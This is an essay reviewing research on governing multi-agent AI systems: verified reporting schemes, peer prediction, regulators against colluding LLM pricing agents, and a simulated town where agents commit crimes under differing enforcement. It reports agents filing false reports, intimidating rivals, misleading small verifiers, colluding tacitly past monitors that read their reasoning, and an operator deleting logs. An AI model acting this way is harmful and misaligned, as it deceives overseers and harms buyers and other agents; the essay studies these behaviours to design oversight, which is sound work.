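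EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings and EscRepVote in four, but all five of Backfire's wins involved prompts that encouraged agents to abuse the reports. Such agents file so many false reports that removing false reporters is an efficient way to find them. With the fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result in the table, which means it removed innocent agents faster than violators. A platform that does not know what kind of misaligned agent it will face has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

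The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. Each score averages eight runs. Ye and Steinhardt reran the penalty factor of 3 when they tested other factors, with four runs per setting. Its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 for fine-tuned marketing agents and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 in the chatbot simulation with agents told to win. Both changes are much larger than the lead Checked has over EscRepVote in the marketing simulation, 3.38 against 3.25.

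EscRepVote, which uses reputation, also spent less on the verifier than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, but it spent 71% more when marketing agents were explicitly told to abuse reports.

### Catching violators and sparing the innocent

A mechanism can score well while removing few violators, because the score measures only how selectively it removes them. A mechanism that removes 10% of violators and 1% of innocents scores about 10, while one that removes 80% of violators and 20% of innocents scores about 4 but leaves far fewer violators active. The first might be preferable for false advertising, but the second would be preferable if each violator could do serious harm.

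Backfire and EscRepVote make this trade-off differently. Backfire can remove an agent for filing a false report, which gives it an extra way to catch bad agents. But any honest mistake can also remove an innocent agent, so its losses of innocent agents cannot fall below the rate at which good agents and the verifier err. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and has to wait until someone else reports that agent for a violation, which makes it slower in some settings. With marketing agents told to win, the two mechanisms had caught a similar share of violators by the last round, but Backfire had removed about twice as many innocent agents.

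How many innocents a mechanism removes also depends on how common violators are. Suppose it removes 40% of violators and 20% of innocents, for a score of about 2. If half of a population of 1,000 are violators, it removes 200 violators and 100 innocents. If only 10 are violators, it removes 4 violators and 198 innocents at the same rates. Fewer violators would also file fewer false reports, so the share of innocents removed would probably fall, but the study can't show by how much because half the agents in its populations were misaligned.

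Removal was the only penalty in the study. Temporary suspension or reduced visibility would do less harm to a wrongly penalized agent, but would also weaken deterrence. An accusation can do damage even if no penalty follows. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by falsely blaming them for problems in work they had done correctly. The most easily swayed of 14 models damaged that work in 60.06% of runs while trying to correct it.

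### How far the verifier can be trusted

All the repairs rely on the verifier, which reads the reporter's written reason before deciding. The two prompts that encouraged abuse also told agents to make their tactics look reasonable, so some agents were told to mislead the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not model a more sophisticated adversary that targets the verifier directly, for example by hiding instructions to it in the written reason. An agent that could reliably fool the verifier would also defeat the reputation rule, because the formula counts every accepted report as valid and would raise the agent's reputation for each successful lie.

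A small verifier may be unreliable when it checks much larger agents. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), small models judged the answers of larger ones and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier has 0.6 billion parameters and their agents have 80 billion, though only about 3 billion are active at a time. The gap in size is at least as large, although judging exam answers is a different task from spotting a rule violation.

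The labels for violators are also imperfect. GPT-5-mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a stronger model found, so some agents labeled innocent had broken rules. GPT-5-mini also read each agent's private reasoning, which the verifier could not see, so an agent that planned a deception and hid it well could be labeled a violator even if the verifier could find no evidence.

The study provides less evidence about deterrence than its subject suggests. Agents saw a list of banned agents but did not learn who had reported whom or whose reports had failed. A liar had no way of knowing that its reputation had dropped, so fear of losing it can hardly have changed its behaviour. The reputation rules limited the effect of false reports, which is closer to prevention than deterrence. This is an advantage against misaligned agents that do not respond to incentives. Keeping reporters anonymous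 also ruled out revenge against them, which might be harder on a real platform.

Each agent had a simple good or bad label, but real agents may be honest about most things and lie only when a rival is worth removing. The fine-tuned agents also looked for ways around the report function. Some used private messages to intimidate competitors or to ask others to report a third agent. A misaligned agent's own reputation doesn't matter if it can persuade reporters with good reputations to accuse its target.

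### Rewarding honest reports without a verifier

Some platforms have no way of verifying a report at all. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, consider a marketplace where language-model sellers invent product features and the platform sees only complaints from buyers. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so even honest sellers get a few. If D is a seller's complaint rate and r its reputation, between 0 and 1, the seller's reputation falls by

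c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. Complaints below the threshold τ cost nothing. In their simulation τ is about 0.075, so a seller with a 6% complaint rate loses nothing, while one with 20% pays for the 12.5 points above the threshold. The term λr makes excess complaints cost a trusted seller more, because buyers scrutinise its claims less and complain less often when misled.

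The threshold protects honest sellers from random noise, but a rival posing as a buyer could push them over it with false reports. Organised false feedback already exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents registered under the blockchain standard ERC-8004, reports that coordinated groups mass-produce reviews and that many agents have no valid feedback left once the suspect reviews are removed.

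*Peer prediction* pays reporters according to how well their reports predict those of others. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) illustrates it with product ratings. In the example, half of all products are good. A good product gives a user a favourable impression 85% of the time, and a bad product does so 45% of the time. A user with an unfavourable impression should still think it 54% likely that the next user's will be favourable. If the platform paid users simply for agreeing, this user would expect to earn more by falsely reporting a favourable impression.

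The platform instead turns each report into a forecast of another user's report. An unfavourable report becomes a forecast of 54% favourable, and a favourable report becomes 71%. The user's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other user actually reported. With an unfavourable impression, the user can expect

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

by reporting it honestly, and

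0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

by lying. Honesty is therefore the better choice, although the platform never learns whether the product is good. The same method could score reports about whether an agent broke a rule.

The advantage is small, at about 0.06, and a reporter may gain more from having a rival removed. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the scores by a constant large enough to outweigh such interests. If removing a rival is worth 3 points, a factor of 60 would be enough. Like a fine, this works only on agents that value the payment.

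A more serious problem is that a reporter does best by being honest only if the other reporter is honest too. Two users who always report a favourable impression each score ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, better than the honest average of about −0.63. Miller and colleagues propose choosing the comparison reporter at random after the reports are in, and balancing the payments so that reporters cannot all gain at once.

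Later versions of peer prediction try to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium for everyone. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no general scheme based on reports alone can guarantee this if reporters can coordinate on something irrelevant but easy to observe, such as the length of an essay they are supposed to grade. Copies of one language model might coordinate this way without communicating, since they are likely to react to the same superficial features.

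Gao and colleagues' alternative is to have a trusted evaluator check a random fraction of the reports. Reporters whose reports are checked earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator, and the rest receive a fixed payment. Honesty is then each reporter's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues also prove that this takes fewer checks than the peer-prediction schemes they examined would need to make honesty the best equilibrium for all reporters. Their result supports Ye and Steinhardt's decision to use a verifier, if the verifier is trustworthy. Gao and colleagues assume that the evaluator may be noisy but is unbiased, and a small model that a clever reporter can mislead does not meet that condition.

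Peer prediction may therefore be most useful where only a weak verifier is available. Qiu and colleagues tested a version in which a small model predicts one participant's answer before and after reading another's, and rewards the second participant for any improvement in the prediction. The method could distinguish honest from deceptive models over 100 times the size of the small model. The participants were models from 2024 or earlier, and the method struggled when there were many liars. In one test with four participants, it rewarded deception once two of them were deceptive. When a smaller model made the predictions, honesty was still rewarded more than deception with two deceptive participants. A population that is half misaligned, like Ye and Steinhardt's, would be close to the limit of what the method can handle.

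Peer prediction also needs at least two independent reports on the same agent, and voluntary reporting often doesn't produce them. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms could occasionally require each agent to review another chosen at random. If two agents reviewed each target, the platform could score their reviews against each other and save a stronger, more expensive verifier for cases where the reviews disagreed. A hostile agent that ignored the payments could still lie in its reviews, but it could no longer choose which agent to lie about.

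## A public regulator for colluding agents

Contracts, mediators and the threat of retaliation help agents cooperate even when their cooperation harms others. A regulator facing a cartel has to do the opposite of a mediator and make cooperation break down.

### Why restraint pays sellers and harms buyers

In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms make the same good at a cost of 40 a unit, and the price is 100 minus half the total quantity. If each makes 40 units, the price is 60 and each earns 20 × 40 = 800. This is an equilibrium because neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. If each makes only 30, the price rises to 70 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900.

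| | B makes 30 | B makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 30** | 900, 900 | 750, 1,000 |
| **A makes 40** | 1,000, 750 | 800, 800 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm earns more by making 40, whatever the other does. As in the earlier example, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

The table leaves out the buyers. When both firms hold back, buyers get 20 fewer units and pay 10 more for each of the rest. What the goods are worth to them, minus what they pay, falls by 700, from 1,600 to 900, while the two firms together gain 200.

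A firm that makes 40 units when its partner expected 30 has defected from the cartel. If it makes the expected 30, it defects instead from the wider rule that sellers should compete, which exists to protect buyers. Only defecting from the wider rule is unsafe. An agent's loyalty is therefore not evidence of good behaviour until we know whom the norm it follows protects.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that major economies punish explicit price-fixing but largely permit *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high just by watching and matching one another. One justification is that people find it very hard to coordinate prices without talking, but this may not be true of AI agents.

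Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had warned in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

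Banning private messages is therefore not enough to stop agents from coordinating. But matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since strong competition between sellers with the same costs would also push them to the same price. The test is how far that price is above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

### The governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a regulator for a Cournot market with two firms and two goods. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making only its cheaper good. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o agents did this without instructions to collude. In both experiments, the agents kept notes between rounds but could not send messages.

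The regulator works from a *governance graph*, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. A program called the Oracle looks for four signals:

- the firms change their output sharply in the same direction in one round;
- their quantities stay unusually close for several rounds;
- one firm dominates the supply of a good;
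- a firm concentrates on one good.

A second program, the Controller, imposes the penalties. It can make only the moves in the published graph, and it records each one in a log that nobody can rewrite. A warning costs nothing. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Suspension forces a firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can earn credits towards a lower penalty after two rounds of better behaviour. Every round, each firm sees a notice giving its own status and its rival's.

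The fines are large enough to make collusion unprofitable if they are likely enough. With this experiment's costs and demand, a firm earns about 1,444 a round under competition and 1,800 in a perfectly divided market. A 35% fine cuts that 1,800 to 1,170. At that rate, collusion becomes less profitable than competition once the chance of a fine in each round exceeds about 56%. At the top rate, the threshold is 20%.

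Neither program uses a language model, so a firm cannot bribe or persuade either of them as members did with the leaders in Baltaji and Varshney's experiment. Outsiders can check the log to see whether the regulator followed its own rules. Checking the log does not protect the market from badly chosen rules or from firms that gain control over who writes them.

### A written prohibition and an enforced rule

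Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regulator with no governance and with a prohibition in each agent's prompt. The prohibition covered coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The prompt also warned that the authorities might be watching, but breaking the prohibition carried no penalty.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs. The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and one firm's dominance of each good exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

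| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 ("severe") | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess dominance of a good by one firm | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The enforced regime lowered the average tier by 1.28 compared with no governance and by 1.20 compared with the prohibition. Both effects are large, at more than 1.2 standard deviations, and the tier fell in all six pairings. The prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the average for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

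The threat of penalties alone did not deter most firms. The regulator took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5. The agents seem to have learned from penalties during the runs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices told firms to diversify across goods and counted their progress towards relief, so agents under the enforced regime received much more specific instructions than those under the prohibition. No condition tested the notices without the fines.

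*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested hidden penalties on two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices. Garra scored the results from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the price a monopolist would charge. With a prompt that stressed profitability, the agents averaged 0.57. A warning that the market was monitored reduced this to 0.24. When Garra instead deducted damages from each firm's profit without warning, the score fell to 0.08. The agents saw only that they were earning less, and their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. Penalties can evidently work without any instruction, although Garra ran each version only seven times, and three of the seven runs with damages still ended above the competitive price.

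Garra's damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. This design follows the economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels, in which a fixed fine alone does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on. Damages that scale with the harm lower that price, because each further price rise adds to the expected penalty.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to make a profit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* suggests that whether prohibitions work depends on the model. Telling a small DeepSeek reasoning model to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93, and also lowered the firms' profits. The same kinds of prompt worked better on GPT-5.4.

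That paper also tested fines set by a language model acting as a "warden", and they did not clearly reduce collusion. The firms' share of the possible gain from collusion fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. A warden that improvises penalties may deter less than a published schedule, but the two experiments also used different models and games, which could explain the difference.

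### What the regulator can see

The collusion tier measures how the firms divide production, not what buyers pay. The table applies the tier's definition to four possible outcomes, using the experiment's costs and demand. Quantities are listed for each good, with its lower-cost producer first.

| Outcome | Quantities | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
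| Divided market, low output | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Divided market, high output | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Competitive shares, low output | 38.2 and 21.8 | 70.0 | 1,582 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near the outcome in the third row. That outcome counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less than under competition, partly because each firm mostly makes the good it can produce cheaply. A regulator that pushed these firms to diversify could leave buyers worse off.

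In the last row, both firms cut output by the same proportion. The price is as high as in the perfectly divided market and each firm earns more than under competition, but the tier is 0 because their market shares have not changed. The Oracle might detect this if both firms cut output in one round. If they did so gradually, the four signals could all change too little to trigger a case.

The profit figures also cast doubt on how much the ungoverned agents overcharged. The two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what they would earn by competing for 28 rounds. If the runs were longer, as Lin and colleagues' 50-round runs were, the firms earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment therefore shows that an enforced rule can change the behaviour it measures, but not that the rule made buyers better off.

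Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The obvious remedy is to monitor prices relative to costs, which is easy in a simulation. But a real regulator seldom knows firms' costs or how much buyers would purchase at other prices, so it has to rely on indirect signs such as market shares.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not help much either. In experiments for the certification proposal, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The firms' share of the possible gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but another model that read their reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched what drove its pricing, even as it kept prices above the competitive level, so an agent can explain itself honestly without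 mentioning anything that looks like a conspiracy.

### The case for incentives at run time

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should rest on the incentives agents face while they operate. Training may leave a model with goals its developers did not intend, and a capable model may ignore its safety instructions when they conflict with a goal. Even agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. The regulator should therefore make violations unprofitable without trying to establish the agents' goals.

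Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm specifies who must or must not do something and under what conditions, and a rule adds an "or else", meaning a sanction for violating it. On this view, training and prompts give an agent only norms, and the governance graph turns them into rules. If the sanction exceeds the most any agent could gain by deviating, no agent benefits from deviating alone.

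They also argue that institutions are easier to verify than agents. Checking 100 agents for harmful pairwise interactions means checking 4,950 pairs, a number that grows roughly with the square of the population. With an institution, a designer can verify one graph once and then only has to track each agent's state.

This saving is real only if the graph's guarantees don't depend on which agents take part. The proof covers one agent deviating at a time, but the members of a cartel deviate together. A regulator would also have to make sure that the expected sanction exceeds each member's gain from the joint scheme, and that gain depends on the market and on how many firms join. Adding agents can create new ways to collude that the original check did not cover.

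The argument also assumes that nobody knows the agents' goals, yet fines on profits deter only agents that care about profit. Suspension would stop any agent, but in a two-firm market it gives the other firm a monopoly. In this experiment's market, the remaining firm would maximize its profit by charging 72.5 for one good and 77.5 for the other, both above the cartel price of 70. It would earn 3,025 a round, so each firm would have a strong reason to get its rival suspended. The Controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough, and those refusals may have left buyers better off.

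### Borrowing from competition law

Competition authorities have tools besides fines. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort anti-collusion mechanisms into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose a version of each for AI agents.

Market design seems to carry over best, because it does not require proof that a particular agent colluded. The European Commission once made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding future price rises, which had let them signal to one another. A platform could similarly delay or aggregate the price data it shows to sellers' agents, and Anthropic's listings board suggests why that might help. Buyers also use public prices, however, so the platform would need to hide them from sellers but not from customers.

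A regulator could also let in new competitors. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market. Garra tested something similar by adding a seller that set random prices centred on the competitive level from before it entered. In every run, both language-model firms then charged less than the competitive benchmark for the new market. Some of this was ordinary competition from a third seller, so the result does not show that the newcomer broke up a tacit agreement.

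Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing agents built on different models, since similar agents may settle on the same high price without communicating. But in the Cournot experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Mixing models may still help in larger groups, but a regulator should not rely on it.

Sanctions are harder to transfer from human cartels to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular decisions, but may be unable to say which part of an agent's training led it to collude. A developer can also reset or slightly modify a punished agent and present it as a new one. Penalizing every sign of coordination would also discourage useful cooperation, such as agreeing on a common data format.

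Leniency programmes promise immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member fears that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A platform could offer the same deal to an agent that hands over its records.

Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee that does not require a firm to confess. The regulator would guarantee the revenue of the first firm to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In the opening example, a firm that cheats on the cartel gains 100 at once and loses 100 in each later round. If the guarantee covers those later losses, cheating is always profitable and the cartel should collapse. The regulator would never have to pay, as long as the other firms also return to competitive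 pricing without starting a price war.

Agents could exploit such schemes by filing false reports, or by taking turns to collude and confess for the reward. A confession also requires an agent to recognise that it is colluding. A truck manufacturer's executives knew what they had agreed to, but an agent that has only learned that matching its rival's price is profitable may have nothing to confess. Banerjee's scheme is better in this respect because the agent only has to notice that cutting its price has become profitable.

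## Prevention and punishment in a simulated town

Experiments on sanctions usually give agents a handful of moves and one or two ways to break the rules. Agents in real deployments have many more, so a penalty for one violation may push them towards another. The company Emergence AI built a simulated town that comes closer to real deployments. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), each of the town's ten residents had more than 120 tools for working, talking, voting, making laws and committing crimes, and the simulation ran for 15 days.

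### Laws without enforcement

The town's rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Residents could file complaints at the police station, but no authority acted on complaints. They could also pass laws or sanction one another if 70% voted in favour. An agent needed credits to recharge its energy and died if its energy reached zero.

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and changed only the model that controlled the residents. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from the paper. The table counts only lies that the researchers confirmed against the towns' records.

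| Model | Crimes | Survivors (of 10) | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime did not determine which towns survived. The Gemini town had by far the most crime and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died within a week because they neglected to keep themselves alive. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied the published logs for *Guardrails Between Agents* and think the deaths were caused by lack of energy, not crime. Each row describes a single run, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs ended similarly.

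The crime counts partly reflect how each model resolved contradictory instructions. Every agent's prompt suggested punching or intimidating others to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model could easily interpret as an invitation to play such a character.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the project's researchers say that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits. The Grok town doesn't fit this explanation, because its residents were fighting within hours and five of the ten had broken the law by the end of the first day.

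A Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes in the all-Claude town but three in the mixed town. After a Gemini agent twice burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole its credits twice. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms around it. But Kade did not commit arson or attack anyone else, and its crimes were three of 4,122 actions. They look more like a victim's revenge in a town where complaints had no effect.

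Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, while the figure for the Grok town covers all ten roles, so the roles may explain part of the difference. Crime in the mixed town also levelled off towards the end. Akkil and colleagues suggest that restraint may have emerged, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten residents had died, as Emergence AI reports.

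### Rebuilding the town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested what enforcement would change. Emergence AI had not released the simulation's code, so the team rebuilt the town from the published prompts, profiles and logs. Their version has 39 tools and runs for two or three simulated days, with each agent taking one turn an hour. All the agents used a Grok model because the original Grok town had been so violent. xAI had retired the version used there, so the team used a later one. They completed 79 runs across four studies, not counting 16 pilots.

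The researchers registered each study's hypotheses in advance. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* argues that such experiments especially need preregistration because they are cheap to run and involve so many design choices that a researcher can easily search for a setup that gives the desired result. The team could still use pilot runs to tune the town before locking each registration. For the second study, they set the reward for crime at the lowest of three levels that produced at least ten crimes a day without enforcement, a rule they had fixed before running the pilots. The amount of crime in the unpoliced town is therefore a product of the design, and only the comparisons between conditions are informative.

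The enforcement relies on a shared record. Whenever an agent uses a tool, it adds an entry with a cryptographic signature that shows who made it. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes the rules that determine which entries count. A set of rules, called a type, is a short published document, and any change to it creates a different document. Each party runs the rules on its own copy of the record and gets the same answer as everyone else, so none has to take another's word.

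### Blocking crimes before they happen

The first study compared an unpoliced town with towns that used several versions of the record. Signing alone made no meaningful difference when nobody acted on the record. The town averaged 12.3 crimes per run without signatures and 8.7 with them, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33.

Under the strict rule, the software blocked every use of the four crime tools (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). Across the four studies, it blocked 341 attempts, and no crimes occurred in the 18 runs with this rule. This is more a check that the software works than a finding about agents, since agents cannot commit crimes with blocked tools. But it confirms that prevention works whatever an agent wants.

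Other versions allowed each type of crime up to a limit based on Australian crime rates, and no run exceeded its limits. In one of these runs, agents reached the limit for intimidation and then switched to punching. A rule that blocks only the most common violation may therefore increase the others.

Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, made 73 of the 87 attempts that the strict rule blocked in the first study. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists "physical confrontations" among the means. Anchor is misaligned by the town's rules, although it roughly follows its instructions.

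Anchor's violence in the rebuilt town came from its profile combined with a Grok model, in a simulation that rewarded crime, and not from the profile alone. In the all-Claude town, an agent with the same profile committed no crimes and proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable. In the mixed town, where the agent with that profile ran on Gemini, it committed three crimes.

### Punishing crimes afterwards

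The second and third studies compared prevention with deterrence. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the criminal was punished at once if the report was proven, by witnesses in one condition and by the signed record in the other. In the second study, agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere, which raised the share of crimes reported to about a third.

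The table gives totals for five runs per condition. Runs lasted three days in the second study and two in the third, so the two studies' totals are not directly comparable.

| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second study, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second study, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
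| Second study, strict rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third study, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Third study, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In the third study, the signed record proved 92% of reports and witnesses proved 42%. This gap is weak evidence of how reliable AI witnesses are, because the program decided at random whether a witness report that matched a real crime counted as proven. It used the rates at which police in New South Wales clear such crimes, which was 48.6% for intimidation, the most common crime. The signed record proved every report that matched a crime, and the three reports it failed to prove didn't match any.

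Punishment had no visible effect on Anchor, which received 54 of the third study's 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or about one turn. Eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to reoffend.

The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof came from witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. Anchor's crimes fell by 19, which is slightly more than half of the overall reduction, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to the other agents. The other agents' crimes did fall by a much larger proportion, 61% against Anchor's 15%. The second study shows a similar pattern, with their crimes falling from 39 to 18 and then 9. These are small numbers from a few runs that varied widely. The five runs with the signed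 record in the third study had between 5 and 43 crimes each.

If the fall among the other nine is real, being punished can explain little of it, because they received only three sanctions between them. They may have responded to the threat of punishment, to seeing Anchor punished, or to a sentence in the prompt. Agents in the signed-record condition read that a reported crime "is always proven", while those in the witness condition read only that it might be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that swapping the two prompts would separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of being told that proof is certain, though one of the prompts would then be false.

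### Why crime still paid

The speed with which Anchor reoffended seems to show that sanctions fail on AI agents. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues also made a rough version of Becker's calculation, and it undermines that conclusion. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost it 210. With about a third of crimes reported, the expected cost of a crime was

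0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

with the signed record, and

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

with witnesses. The offender could therefore expect to come out ahead by 11 points in the first case and 46 in the second. An agent that cared only about influence and understood the odds perfectly would have gone on committing crimes in both conditions.

The signed record, which made proof certain, came close to making crime unprofitable. It would have done so if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes or if the penalty had been above about 242. With witnesses, it would have taken a reporting rate of 78% or a penalty of about 500. The penalty in the third study was therefore too small to make crime unprofitable, so the study can't show how agents respond to one that is large enough.

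Separate evidence suggests that Anchor would not have responded to a larger penalty either. Anchor was instructed in its profile to produce conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The researchers also ran six pairs of towns, with one town in each pair lacking the effects of influence, including the reward for crime. Crime was lower without those effects in three pairs and higher in the other three. If Anchor had been committing crimes for the reward, removing it should have made a clearer difference.

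The results therefore show only that sanctions failed to deter one agent whose instructions favoured conflict, when the penalty still left it better off committing crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that they mainly tested sanctions against a single offender, and that deterrence may work better where more agents commit crimes. The obvious follow-up is to repeat the simulation with a penalty above 242 and without giving any agent Anchor's profile.

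The town could also have caught far more criminals without changing the penalty. In the signed-record condition, the record showed every crime and the tool used to commit it. A program could have read the record and punished every offender, which would have raised the expected cost to 210. This town wouldn't need such a program, since one that can recognise a crime tool can also block it. But some actions become harmful only because of what happens later, as when a seller takes payment and never delivers. A platform can't block these in advance, but it could search the record for them instead of waiting for a victim to complain.

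### Attacks on the agents that report

Agents that reported crimes risked being attacked by the criminals they had reported. In the second study, criminals committed 28 such crimes in the witness condition and 33 in the signed-record condition, 25 of those in a single run. The figures for the third study were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these attacks as retribution, but Anchor attacked its neighbours constantly, so some of its victims would have been reporters by chance. The study does not compare how often Anchor attacked the same agents before and after they reported it.

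Other evidence on retaliation is mixed. In the public goods games that Teo ran, being punished in one round barely changed how likely agents were to punish others in the next. But Kade's thefts in the mixed town were plainly a response to the fires. Agents in the towns had names, memories and a list of past relationships, all of which make it easier to hold a grudge.

Even a modest risk of attack would lead a selfish agent to leave reporting to others. Hiding reporters' names, as Ye and Steinhardt did, would help, but names are harder to hide when the report is a signed entry in a record that all the parties hold. Prevention and automatic searches of the record would both avoid the problem, since neither needs an agent to report.

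### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log could have done the same job. In their fourth study, they examined what happens when the platform's operator is dishonest.

The ten agents belonged to three organisations. Organisation C had Anchor and three others, and A and B had three agents each. In the central version, C hosted the platform, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged the reports. When C cheated, a script let crimes by C's agents through and deleted them from the log. Every four hours, the script also made one of C's agents falsely accuse an agent of A or B.

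In the shared version, each organisation kept its own copy of the record and ran its own checks. An action went ahead only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's own found a signed entry for the crime. C therefore had no say over its own agents' actions, and could not get an agent convicted unless an honest organisation agreed.

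| | Crimes | Attempts refused | Agents' own complaints upheld | Scripted false reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | – | – |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | – | – |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | – | 0 of 55 |

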